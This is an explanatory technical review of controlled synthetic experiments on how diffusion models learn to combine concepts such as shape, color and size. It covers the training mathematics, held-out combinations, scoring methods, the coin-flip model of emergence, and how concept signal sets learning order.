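# Controlled synthetic studies of how diffusion models learn to combine concepts

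## Diffusion models and the design of a toy experiment

A diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into an image by removing the noise a little at a time. Stable Diffusion and many other text-to-image systems work this way. Much of their appeal is that they can make pictures nobody has photographed or drawn, such as a chair in the shape of an avocado. To do this, a model has to combine concepts that appeared separately in its training data. The same model can succeed on one request and fail on another that looks no harder. Compositional generalization is the ability to generate a combination correctly when the training data contain each of its parts but never that combination.

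Since 2023, several groups have studied how diffusion models learn to combine concepts by training small models from scratch on synthetic pictures of plain geometric objects. They withhold some combinations of shape, color and size from training, then test whether the model can draw them.

### How a diffusion model works

Training starts by spoiling images. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the recipe that most of the toy studies follow. Take a clean training image $x_0$ and a sheet of static $\epsilon$ of the same size, in which every pixel value is an independent draw from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance one. Then mix the two:

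$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The index $t$ gives the noise level and runs from 1 to a maximum $T$, which Ho and colleagues set at 1,000. As $t$ increases, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 on a preset schedule, so $x_1$ looks almost exactly like the original and $x_{1000}$ is almost pure noise.

The network receives three inputs: the noisy image $x_t$, the noise level $t$ and a condition $c$, which tells the model what to draw. From these it must predict the static. If $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)$ stands for its prediction, with $\theta$ for its adjustable weights, the training loss is the mean squared error

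$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{(x_0,c),\,\epsilon,\,t}\Big[\big\lVert\,\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\,\big\rVert^2\Big].$$

The average runs over training images paired with their conditions, draws of static, and noise levels. Each training step picks one of each (in practice a batch), mixes the image with the static, compares the prediction with the true static, and adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the error. The original derivation from probability theory gives each noise level its own weighting in this average; Ho and colleagues dropped the weighting and got better images. Their formula doesn't include a condition. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023), the first toy study discussed here, adds one as an extra input.

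The condition matters mostly at high noise, where a red circle and a blue triangle look much the same and only the condition separates them. At low noise, a red circle is still visible in the image, so the network hardly needs the condition.

Sampling runs the process backwards. It starts from pure static $x_T$ and repeats, for $t$ from $T$ down to 1,

$$x_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t-\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\right)+\sigma_t z,$$

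where $\alpha_t=\bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}$, $z$ is fresh static (left out at the last step) and $\sigma_t$ sets how much of it to add. Each pass subtracts a scaled portion of the predicted noise. Because the starting static differs from run to run, one condition yields many different images, for example circles of the right color in different places, and experimenters therefore judge a model on a few dozen samples per condition. Some also exaggerate the effect of the condition during sampling, a technique known as classifier-free guidance.

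The predicted noise has a second meaning, and much of the theory in this field rests on it. The score is the gradient of the log-density of noisy images: at any noisy image, it points in the direction of pixel changes along which probability rises fastest. Suppose first that the clean image $x_0$ is known. Then $x_t$ follows a Gaussian centered on $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0$ with variance $1-\bar\alpha_t$, and differentiating its log-density gives

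$$\nabla_{x_t}\log q(x_t\mid x_0)=-\frac{x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0}{1-\bar\alpha_t}=-\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

During sampling, of course, there is no known clean image. Many clean images could have produced the same $x_t$, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of the noise over all of them, weighted by how probable each one is. As *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains, the same averaging turns the scores for single clean images into the score for noisy images as a whole. A well-trained network thus supplies

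$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t\mid c)\approx-\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

*Understanding Diffusion Models* (2022) gives the intuition: noise corrupted the image, so a step in the opposite direction makes it more probable.

These formulas also show why compositional generalization is a puzzle. The loss averages only over conditions that occur in training. If no training image has the condition "small blue triangle", no term of the loss involves it, and two networks with identical training loss may draw entirely different images for it. The output for an unseen condition depends on how a network's architecture and training history extend the function it learned from the training conditions. Researchers can't determine this from the training loss, so they have to generate the images and inspect them.

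These studies use two kinds of network. A U-Net passes the image through layers that shrink it and then enlarge it again. A diffusion transformer cuts the image into patches and processes them as a sequence. In both, a few extra layers first turn the condition into vectors. Okawa and colleagues join these vectors to the image features inside a U-Net. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) put them before the patches in a transformer's sequence.

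### Why large text-to-image models are poor subjects

The obvious experiment is to give an existing system unusual prompts, which Okawa and colleagues did to motivate their study. Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced lizards and goldfish in novel colors, but when asked for colored pandas, it tended to tint the background or the lighting instead of the panda. They suspect, plausibly, that the training data contained pandas in only one coloring, but this is very hard to check.

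Training sets for such systems can contain billions of captioned images. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, point out that in real data it is difficult to establish whether two concepts ever appear together in a given arrangement. A failure may therefore be due to missing data, while a success may be recall. Sethi and colleagues note that prompt-following benchmarks do not resolve this, because their scores cannot separate generalization from the retrieval of familiar patterns.

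Photographs also vary in many ways at once. Pictures of pandas differ from pictures of goldfish in color, background, pose and how common they are. Nobody can find two large sets of photographs that differ in only one of these ways, so a difference in the model's success could have several causes.

Some errors come from the text encoder, which converts the prompt into vectors for the image network. *TIE* (2026) reports that encoders from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, often lose compositional detail, so that a requested object goes missing or a color lands on the wrong object. *ORCA* (2026) observes that such failures persist in newer systems that add a second encoder, T5, and argues that the information is present but in a form the image network does not learn to use. These explanations call for different fixes, but an image with the wrong colors is consistent with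 both.

A toy model can isolate the encoder's contribution. Sethi and colleagues trained a network to draw circles of given radii, first supplying the radius as a number and then as a CLIP embedding of a sentence stating it. Both versions drew the trained radii perfectly. On radii between the trained ones, accuracy was 96.8% with numbers and 13.3% with sentences. The CLIP version was trained only once, but the images and the rest of the network were the same, and a gap that large is reason enough to keep text out of an experiment that isn't about the text encoder.

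### Synthetic images and withheld combinations

Researchers can solve this problem by making the data themselves. Okawa and colleagues rendered 5,000 images of 28 by 28 pixels, each with one object on a blank background. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) used images of 32 by 32 pixels, and a standard training run took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. Because runs are this short, a group can repeat them with different random seeds, change one property of the data at a time, and test the model at many points during training. Okawa and colleagues compare their models to the mice and fruit flies used in neuroscience. They warn that, as with research on those animals, this work yields hypotheses, which need further tests before anyone draws conclusions about large models.

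This approach was used on other models before diffusion models. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, borrowed methods from cognitive psychology and trained two earlier families of image generators, generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders, on designed datasets to see which new combinations the models would produce. In parallel, other researchers asked whether internal codes that keep each property separate ("disentangled" codes) would lead to generalization. Montero and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, concluded that such codes are not enough for the harder cases.

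In these experiments, a *concept* is a property of the image that the experimenter sets, such as shape. A *concept value* is one setting of that property, such as triangle. A *combination* has one value for each concept, such as small blue triangle. If $n$ concepts have $k_1,\dots,k_n$ values, there are $k_1\times\dots\times k_n$ combinations. Other properties, typically the object's position, vary freely so that each combination covers many distinct images.

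The *concept distance* between two combinations $A=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ and $B=(b_1,\dots,b_n)$ is the number of values in which they differ:

$$d(A,B)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[a_i\neq b_i].$$

A *held-out combination* is absent from training, although each of its values occurs there. The relevant distance for such a combination is to the nearest training combination. Okawa and colleagues represent combinations and their distances as a *concept graph*, with a node for every combination and an edge between any two at distance 1. Their standard case has shape (circle or triangle), size (large or small) and color (red or blue), so there are eight combinations and the graph is a cube. Training uses one corner, the large red circle, and its three neighbors.

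| Combination | In training | Distance to nearest training combination |
|---|---|---|
| large red circle | yes | 0 |
| large red triangle | yes | 0 |
| large blue circle | yes | 0 |
| small red circle | yes | 0 |
| large blue triangle | no | 1 |
| small red triangle | no | 1 |
| small blue circle | no | 1 |
| small blue triangle | no | 2 |

Park and colleagues often work with one face of the cube, where the shape is fixed to a circle. They train on large red, large blue and small red circles, and hold out small blue ones.

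The edges, which join combinations that differ in one concept, matter as much as the nodes. Suppose a model is trained only on large red circles and small blue circles. Both sizes and both colors occur in its data, but the size and color entries of the condition always change together. A network that took both properties from the color entry and ignored the size entry would fit these data perfectly, but it would produce a large red circle when asked for a small one. Training on two combinations joined by an edge removes this ambiguity, because only one entry of the condition and one property of the image differ between them. For $n$ concepts with two values each, a corner and its neighbors include a change in every concept and use only $n+1$ of the $2^n$ combinations. With ten concepts, that is 11 out of 1,024, so a model that learns concepts separately could need far fewer combinations in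 its training data.

Concept distance is a crude measure, and Okawa and colleagues describe it as a null model. It treats a change from red to blue as equal to a change from circle to triangle, though the two alter the pixels by very different amounts.

The form of the condition also matters. Okawa and colleagues use tuples of zeros and ones. Park and colleagues supply the actual size and the red, green and blue intensities, so "red" is a small range of reds. Jeong and colleagues use one-hot vectors, lists of zeros with a single 1 marking the chosen value, in which no value is closer to any other. They object that continuous inputs such as color intensities give a model dense coverage of the possible combinations, which real captions do not offer. Their objection is a fair warning against comparing accuracies across studies, because a model can exploit the ordering of continuous inputs, which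 one-hot vectors lack.

Withholding combinations can accidentally remove a value from training or shrink the dataset. If the held-out combinations include every appearance of one color, the experiment tests an unseen color rather than a new combination. Jeong and colleagues avoid this by arranging two concepts with ten values each in a 10 by 10 grid and removing whole diagonals. Every row and column then loses the same number of cells, so every value stays in training. They also draw more images of the remaining combinations to keep the total amount of data about the same.

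### Unseen combinations and unseen values

"Out of distribution" usually describes anything a model did not see in training, which covers three different tests. Sethi and colleagues run all three. They train on circles with whole-number radii from 5 to 20 pixels. Requesting a radius of 12.5 tests interpolation to an unseen value inside the training range, while requesting a radius of 25 tests extrapolation to a value outside it. They also train on size and position together, then test an unseen combination by requesting a size and a position that each appeared in training, but never with each other.

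Results from one test may not transfer to another, even when both are loosely called "recombination". *Lost in Latent Space* (2022) cites earlier work in which variational autoencoders with highly disentangled codes succeeded when the training data lacked a single combination, but failed when it lacked all combinations of some subset of the properties. Some tests are also impossible for certain concepts. There is no value between circle and triangle, and a one-hot condition cannot represent a value outside its list.

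When each value of a concept covers a range, such as the shades of red, a test of recombination can be hard to separate from a test of interpolation. Park and colleagues vary how different red and blue look. When they bring the two colors closer together, they narrow the range of shades within each color in the same proportion. Otherwise, a model could appear to recombine color with size when it was only interpolating between shades.

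A high score on unseen values may also mean very little. Sethi and colleagues calculated how well a trivial rule would score if it always drew the nearest training value. Inside the training range, it scores about 70% for size and 100% for position and rotation, because the training values are so close together that the nearest one falls within the scoring tolerance. Outside the range, it scores 7.1% for size and 11.2% for rotation. Success at interpolation on a fine grid therefore needs to be compared with this baseline before it counts as evidence. For held-out combinations, the corresponding rule draws the nearest training combination, which always has at least one concept wrong. It scores zero if all concepts must be right, but if each concept is scored separately, it gets two of three right at distance 1.

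### Scoring the generated images

Each run produces thousands of images, too many to judge by eye, so the studies automate the evaluation in two ways. One is the *probe*, a classifier that predicts concept values from an image. Okawa and colleagues train a separate linear classifier for shape, color and size, generate 50 images per condition, and count an image as correct only if all three classifiers return the requested values. Random guessing would succeed one time in eight. Their probes made no errors on new images from the original synthetic data.

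A probe can misjudge generated images for two reasons. A classifier with two outputs must choose one, so it labels even a shapeless smear a circle or a triangle, and the smear may be counted as correct. A probe trained only on the diffusion model's own training combinations would also have to generalize to the held-out ones, which is the ability being tested. Park and colleagues reduce both risks by training the probe on a larger and more varied set of 4,096 images per class, with sizes and colors spread as widely as possible without overlap between classes. Jeong and colleagues face an additional problem because their diffusion model works on compressed images that a separate network decodes. They checked that their classifiers stay close to 100% accurate on images that had been compressed and decoded.

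Probes are weakest on values they have not seen in training. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) trained more than 2,000 models of 17 types to predict properties such as size and position from images. When a value fell outside the training range, the models tended to predict one closer to the training average. A probe trained on radii up to 20 would therefore probably underestimate the radius of a perfect circle of radius 25, and a correct image would be scored as a failure. More reassuringly, when only one property was out of range, the models still predicted the others fairly well. Unseen combinations of properties also lowered accuracy, badly on photographs of real objects but much less on one set of simple rendered scenes.

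The probe may be wrong about photographs, even in familiar cases. Okawa and colleagues ran a test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and their classifiers reached 96% accuracy for gender, 95% for hair color and 86% for smiling. If the classifiers' errors are independent, a perfect generator would score only about 78% on all three together.

The other method, used by Sethi and colleagues, measures the image directly instead of relying on a trained classifier. To measure size, the program separates the object from the background with a brightness threshold, counts the object's pixels to get its area $A$, and computes the radius as $\sqrt{A/\pi}$. The image passes if the area shared by the object and an ideal circle of the requested radius is at least 90% of the total area the two cover, which allows a radius error of about 5%. Position must be right to within 2 pixels and rotation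 to within 5 degrees. The procedure does not depend on a training range, so it measures a circle of radius 25 as well as one of radius 12, which makes it better suited to testing extrapolation. It returned 100% on correctly rendered images of the kinds used in their main tests.

Rules fail when an image violates their assumptions. Thresholding by brightness failed on textured backgrounds, so Sethi and colleagues used color saturation instead. Objects that touch can merge into one blob and fail the shape test even when they are well drawn. The color rule picks the nearest of eight palette colors, so a muddy orange still counts as orange. Probes have the same problem with forced choices. For shape, Sethi and colleagues allowed a "no match" result for objects that are elongated or fit badly.

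## Why unseen combinations become possible late and suddenly

Okawa and colleagues trained a small U-Net on the large red circle and its three neighbors and tracked when it became able to draw each of the cube's eight combinations. (They once describe the blue neighbor as small, but their captions and argument require a large blue circle.) In every epoch, or pass through the training images, they scored the network's drawings by multiplying the three probes' probabilities for the requested shape, size and color, so an image with one concept clearly wrong scored close to zero.

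The network learned the training combinations first. It produced rough shapes and sizes by epoch 4, but up to epoch 10 it drew most objects in red, whatever color the condition specified. Around epoch 20 it began to draw blue objects for held-out combinations at distance 1, such as the large blue triangle. The small blue triangle, at distance 2, stayed red until around epoch 40, when it turned blue and its accuracy rose sharply.

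Separate curves for the three concepts show that the network got the shape and size of the small blue triangle right well before its color. Color was also the last concept it got right for the other two blue combinations, while for the small red triangle the last was shape. Okawa and colleagues link the delay in color to the scarcity of blue, since three of the four training combinations are red. But three of the four are also circles, and three are large. If the four combinations are about equally common in the data, blue, triangle and small are equally rare, so scarcity alone can't explain why color came last.

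The order by distance held up in a larger experiment. Okawa and colleagues added a fourth concept, a white or black background, which gives 16 combinations at distances of up to 3. Accuracy rose first at distance 1, then at 2 and finally at 3. A network without global attention, a component that relates distant parts of the image, also showed the original pattern. Results from mirrored training sets fit the theory less well. For these, Okawa and colleagues moved the same arrangement of four combinations to other corners of the cube, which leaves all the distances unchanged. The network generated correct images for all eight combinations after training on one mirrored set, but after training on another it drew triangles when the condition specified small circles.

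### The coin-flip model

Okawa and colleagues offer a model, simple enough to solve by hand, to explain the late, sudden success. In this model, drawing a combination takes $n$ abilities, such as making an object blue or making it small. At each training step, the network independently gains each missing ability with probability $p$, and it never loses an ability it has gained.

After $t$ steps an ability is still missing only if all $t$ tosses failed, which has probability $(1-p)^t$. The network therefore has that ability with probability $1-(1-p)^t$. If the coins are independent, the probability that it has all $n$ abilities is

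$$P=\big(1-(1-p)^t\big)^n.$$

To find when $P$ reaches a threshold $P^*$, take the $n$-th root of both sides, which gives $(1-p)^t=1-(P^*)^{1/n}$, and then take logarithms:

$$t^*=\frac{\log\!\big(1-(P^*)^{1/n}\big)}{\log(1-p)},$$

rounded up to a whole step. With $p=0.05$, the waiting times are as follows.

| Abilities needed ($n$) | Step at which $P$ reaches 10% | Step at which $P$ reaches 90% |
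|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 45 |
| 2 | 8 | 58 |
| 3 | 13 | 66 |
| 8 | 28 | 85 |

Learning eight abilities takes less than twice as long as learning one. When $n$ is large, $1-(P^*)^{1/n}$ is close to $-\ln(P^*)/n$, so the waiting time grows with the logarithm of $n$, and each doubling of $n$ adds about 13.5 steps. Each additional two-valued concept, however, doubles the number of combinations, so eight abilities allow 256. Okawa and colleagues infer that a network trained for long enough will gain an "explosion of capabilities".

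This model explains lateness better than suddenness, because adding abilities mainly lengthens the flat stretch before the climb. Okawa and colleagues describe its curves as sharper for larger $n$, which is true relative to the waiting time. With eight abilities, $P$ reaches 90% at about three times the step at which it reached 10%, compared with 15 times for one ability. But the climb from 10% to 90% takes more training steps with eight abilities (57) than with one (42).

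$P$ is also a probability across many training runs, whereas the experimental curves show the share of correct images within a run. In any single run of the coin-flip model, the combination becomes available all at once when the last ability arrives, but this jump is built into the model by the assumption that each ability arrives in one step.

The model's timing is hard to test with the published results. The ratio of two waiting times doesn't depend on $p$, but it does depend on the threshold. The model predicts that two abilities take 1.3 times as long as one at a threshold of 90%, and 1.8 times as long at 50%. The network took about twice as long to produce blue objects at distance 2 as at distance 1. That is close to the 50% prediction, and both measured times are approximate, so they can't rule the model out.

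### Does the jump come from the score?

In the same year, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used nearly the same formula to argue for almost the opposite conclusion in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They studied abilities that seem absent from small language models and appear abruptly in larger ones. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer (a digit, say) right with probability $q$, and $q$ rises smoothly with model size. A score that requires all $L$ tokens to be right is then about $q^L$, which for a long answer stays near zero before climbing steeply. The number of wrong tokens, about $L(1-q)$, falls smoothly.

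Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family in this way, and the jumps disappeared even though the answers were the same. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under one of two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit.

The same objection applies to the small blue triangle. When Okawa and colleagues added the three concept accuracies instead of multiplying them, the score rose much more smoothly. They call this smoothness deceptive because an image with only the color wrong still gets two-thirds of the full score.

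Multiplication can't account for the jump either. Once shape and size accuracy are close to 1, the product of the three accuracies is nearly equal to color accuracy, so the late rise in the score for the small blue triangle is mostly the late rise in color accuracy. Multiplication changes the shape of a curve when several concepts improve together. For example, if accuracy on each of three concepts rises from 50% to 80%, the product rises from 12.5% to 51%. The experiment for which the term "multiplicative emergence" was coined is therefore a rather poor example of it. Park and colleagues avoid the product by plotting color accuracy against size accuracy, and the path of a held-out combination still turns abruptly during training.

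The color curve may still contain a threshold, because the color probe classifies every image as either red or blue. A gradual change through purple could therefore look like a switch. Measuring hue directly would settle this. An apparently flat start may also conceal slow progress if there are too few test images. Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test data for models that had seemed to score zero and found that their accuracy was above chance. With 50 images per combination, a model with a true success rate of 6% produces no correct images about one time in 20.

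Another reply is that the strict score is the one that matters in use. Wei's *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* points out that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that any partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares the dispute to an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle, whose jump height increases steadily while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks also need several things to go right at once, and often nobody knows in advance how to split these tasks into predictable parts.

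The product is worth reporting because a person who wants a small blue triangle has little use for a small red one. But a sudden rise in the product isn't necessarily evidence of a sudden change inside the network. The separate concept curves are a better guide to whether such a change happened.

Some sudden jumps remain even under a continuous measure of performance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using hundreds of random seeds. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The clusters remained when the researchers measured error continuously instead of marking each answer right or wrong. As the models got larger, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most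 common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

Much as in the coin-flip picture, each run either has the ability or lacks it, but here the probability of having it changes smoothly with model size instead of training time. Diffusion models may split in a similar way. In five runs by Park and colleagues, some models learned to draw the held-out small blue circle almost perfectly, while others failed. A curve averaged over runs could then look gradual even though every successful run improves suddenly.

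A review of language models, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some sudden jumps in ability but not others. Another review, *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), cites work by Du and colleagues in which abilities appeared once the training loss fell to a threshold, even when measured with a continuous metric.

### Are the abilities independent and permanent?

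Okawa and colleagues' own results are evidence against independence. Around epoch 20, the network could make the held-out objects at distance 1 blue. These were the large blue triangle and the small blue circle, which together include every attribute of the small blue triangle. If "make it blue" were a single ability that the network either had or lacked, the small blue triangle should have appeared at about the same time, but it took another 20 epochs. In general, the farther a combination was from the training data, the later the network learned to make it blue. The network seems to have learned to make particular kinds of object blue, and then needed more training to extend this to others.

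The assumption of equal speeds fails as well. Suppose color has $p=0.01$, while shape and size keep $p=0.05$. Color alone takes about 230 steps to reach 90%. By then the other two are almost certain to be present, so all three together also take about 230 steps. The slowest ability determines the total time, and the number of concepts hardly matters. *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2024) derives such unequal speeds from a simplified version of the task, in which the network learns concepts sooner if they have a stronger signal or more varied examples.

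*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tests independence more directly, in language models that had learned several operations on strings of digits. If errors on two operations are independent, the accuracy on both together should equal the product of the separate accuracies. When a model had to apply both in one call, accuracy fell significantly below this product in nearly every case, even if the model was good at each operation alone. With two calls, the prediction was almost exact (88.2% against 88.5% for a model with 7 billion parameters). For these models, combining two operations in one call therefore added errors that a multiplicative account does not include.

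Whether the network keeps its abilities also matters, especially when a combination requires several. If the network loses each ability with probability $r$ per step, the chance that it has a given ability settles at $p/(p+r)$. When $r$ is a tenth of $p$, that chance is 91% for one ability, 75% for three together and 47% for eight, however long training continues. Real networks do lose some of what they learn. Yang and colleagues found that a diffusion model's accuracy on an unseen combination can fall for a time before rising again, and in a fine-tuning test by Okawa and colleagues, new combinations overwrote older ones.

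The role of chance is also open to doubt. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) calculates how learning proceeds instead of treating it as random. Rydel trained linear networks on facts about relations between made-up entities, then tested whether they could apply rules such as "relation $x$ followed by relation $y$ amounts to relation $z$" to facts absent from training. In the simplest network, the error in a rule is a sum of terms that each shrink as $e^{-\lambda t/\tau}$. The learning rate and the number of facts set the time scale $\tau$, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly the training facts constrain one part of the network's representation. A rule that relies on weakly constrained parts therefore takes longer to learn.

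Rydel predicted when each of 16 rules would start to work from the training facts and the starting weights. In the simplest network, the median times ranged from 4,000 to 21,438 epochs. Measurements were taken every 25 epochs, and the median prediction error was zero. Chance could not produce such consistent differences between rules if every rule had the same odds of starting to work.

Rydel also found that when the facts left a rule undetermined, another 2,000 epochs of training on the same facts changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Adding one fact that determined the rule raised accuracy to 77% in the simplest network and 100% in deeper ones over the same period. In the coin-flip model, by contrast, every ability appears with enough training. Rydel's networks are linear and do not generate images, but Okawa and colleagues saw a comparable failure in a diffusion model when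 they trained it on four combinations that were not all neighbors.

*How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (2025) offers another explanation based on the data. Its training examples came from a simple grammar whose rules combine small pieces into larger ones at several levels. The diffusion models learned the local rules first and the deeper ones later, in line with the amount of data each level required. On this account, an ability arrives late because its rule is harder to detect in the data. This explanation does not depend on multiplying separate abilities together, but it concerns nested rules, which the toy images of single objects lack.

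The least demanding claim in the hypothesis, that models learn parts before wholes, has the most support in larger models. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals, through the training of nine language models. The models mostly learned composite tasks after their components, but there were exceptions, which would be impossible if a model strictly had to learn every part first. Some of the exceptions may be noise, because the study had only about 20 checkpoints per model and counted a task as learned once accuracy reached a threshold.

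## How the visual strength of a concept sets the order of learning

In the cube experiment, color was the last concept the network got right for the small blue triangle, and the scarcity of blue could not explain why. Park and colleagues argue that a network learns a concept sooner when changing it alters the image more. They call the amount of change the *concept signal*. Turning a red circle blue alters every pixel inside it, while shrinking it slightly alters only a thin ring at its edge. If the two colors are nearly alike and the two sizes differ greatly, size has the stronger signal.

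Let $G$ be the process that turns a list of concept values $z=(z_1,\dots,z_n)$ into an image, which in a toy study is the drawing program. The signal of concept $i$ is the size of the derivative of the image with respect to that concept:

$$\sigma_i=\left|\frac{\partial G(z)}{\partial z_i}\right|.$$

This definition doesn't quite fit the experiments if taken literally. There is no derivative between a circle and a triangle. And if color consists of red, green and blue intensities, a small change in intensity changes the pixels by the same amount whether the dataset's colors are vivid or dull. The experiments vary the whole gap between, say, the reds and the blues, so in practice the signal is the difference $\Delta$ between two images that differ in one concept.

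### Why squared error favors the stronger signal

Take two equally common training images, a red circle and a blue circle of the same size in the same place, with enough noise on top to hide the color. A network that makes no use of the color entry must give the same answer for both. Its best guess at the clean image is their average, which is half of $\Delta$ away from each. The network predicts noise instead of the clean image, and the mixing formula converts one error into the other, giving a squared error of

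$$\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\cdot\frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}{4}.$$

A network that uses the color entry avoids this error, so the benefit of learning color grows with the square of its signal. In one strong setting, Park and colleagues center the reds on intensities of (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and the blues on (0.1, 0.1, 0.9). In a weak setting, the centers are (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.6). The squared difference per pixel is 1.28 in the strong setting and 0.08 in the weak one, so four times the contrast gives 16 times the benefit. Gradient descent makes the largest changes to the weights that reduce the loss most, so the network should learn the stronger concept first. Yang and colleagues derive this order for linear networks.

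The argument is less secure for the networks in these experiments. In *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias*, Wang and Pehlevan (2025) solved the training of linear diffusion models and found that the time to learn a direction of variation in the images is roughly inversely proportional to its variance, so a direction with a tenth of the variance takes about ten times as long. Fully connected networks trained on photographs of faces still tended to learn high-variance directions first, but for most directions a tenth of the variance meant only two to three times as long. In a standard convolutional U-Net, this order was "essentially absent" because the network learned many directions almost at once.

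Park and colleagues also use a convolutional U-Net, so this variance effect alone can't explain the order they observe. The two results may still be compatible, because Wang and Pehlevan model images without a condition, whereas in Park and colleagues' experiments, learning a concept means learning to use an entry of the condition, which reaches the U-Net through small fully connected layers. Nobody has tested whether those layers preserve the order.

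### Changing the contrast

To test the effect of concept signal, Park and colleagues drew 2,048 images per class, with the circle at a random position. They again held out small blue circles and trained on the other three classes. They varied the contrast between red and blue in one series of datasets and the difference in size between large and small circles in another. For each concept, they counted the training steps until the images for the unseen small blue circle were right 80% of the time, and defined the learning speed as the inverse of that number.

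The network learned color faster when the colors were farther apart, and the same was true of size. Learning was measured on a combination absent from the training data, so the network may have been able to apply each concept to its training data earlier. The results did not change qualitatively across a search over batch sizes, network widths, learning rates and other settings. Yang and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the original study, repeated the experiment and found that changing the color contrast alone could reverse the order in which the network learned size and color.

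Contrast may not explain all of the faster learning, because the range of shades within each color widens along with the contrast, and Yang and colleagues found that more varied examples also speed up learning. But contrast probably explains most of it, because the variation within a color is small compared with the difference between colors. In one example, the red intensity of a red circle lies between 0.7 and 0.9, and the average gap to blue is 0.6 if the blues mirror the reds.

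The signals are also not fully separate. In a version with background color as a third concept, changing one concept's signal had the largest effect on how quickly the network learned that concept, but it also affected how quickly the network learned the others. This may be partly because a larger circle has more pixels to recolor, so changing the sizes also changes the color signal.

### Reading a path through concept space

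*Concept space* has one axis for each concept, and a classifier places the generated images along these axes. For color and size, let the horizontal axis run from red (0) to blue (1) and the vertical axis from large (0) to small (1). Large red circles then belong at the bottom left and small blue ones at the top right. Park and colleagues give the network the same condition at many stages of training, average the classifier's outputs over 32 images from each of five runs, and join the resulting points into a path.

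A path along the diagonal would mean the network learns both concepts at the same pace. A path that rises first and then moves right means the network learns size before color.

For the unseen small blue circle, the paths bend strongly. The images first drift toward small red circles when size has the stronger signal, and toward large blue ones when color does. In this phase, which Park and colleagues call *concept memorization*, the network responds to an unseen condition with images that resemble the training combination favored by the stronger signal. The term doesn't mean that the network copies individual training images. The greater the imbalance between the signals, the closer the path comes to the wrong corner and the longer the network takes to generalize.

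The detour ends at a training combination, probably because every small circle in the training set is red. A network that uses the size entry but not yet the color entry can draw all small circles in red without making any error on them in training. It makes color errors only on large circles, which come in both colors. Given the condition for a small blue circle, this network produces a small red one. Even after it learns to color large circles correctly, it can keep ignoring the color entry for small ones without increasing the training loss.

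The path then turns suddenly toward the correct corner. The training loss shows nothing unusual at this point, which is roughly when interventions on the model begin to make it produce small blue circles. Park and colleagues saw the same sequence with three concepts. The output for an unseen combination at first resembled the training combination that matched it in the two concepts with the stronger signals, then moved away from that combination.

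If training stopped before the turn, the model's failure would be misleading. When size has the stronger signal, a model asked for a small blue circle produces a well-formed small red one. Tests on the training combinations could miss this problem, and someone who noticed it might conclude that the model cannot combine size with color, when it may only need more training. However, more training doesn't always help. In one run with three concepts, where size had the strongest signal, the model still got two unseen combinations wrong after 80,000 steps, four times the usual length of training.

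### An equation with a moving target

Park and colleagues also wrote down a small equation that traces similar paths. Take the case in which size has the stronger signal, and let $z_c$ and $z_s$ be the positions on the color and size axes. The size target is fixed at 1 (small) from the start. The color target moves:

$$d(t)=\tilde z+\frac{\hat z-\tilde z}{1+e^{-(t-\hat t)}}.$$

Here $\tilde z$ is the initial, biased target, which is 0 (red), and $\hat z$ is the correct one, which is 1 (blue). The fraction is an S-shaped curve, so $d(t)$ stays near 0 until about time $\hat t$ and then climbs to 1. The point $(z_c,z_s)$ moves downhill on the surface

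$$L=\frac{1}{2a}\big(d(t)-z_c\big)^2+\frac{a}{2}\big(1-z_s\big)^2,$$

whose lowest point is the current target. This $L$ is separate from the loss that trains the network. Moving downhill means following $-\nabla L$, which gives one equation per concept:

$$\frac{dz_c}{dt}=\frac{d(t)-z_c}{a},\qquad \frac{dz_s}{dt}=a\,(1-z_s).$$

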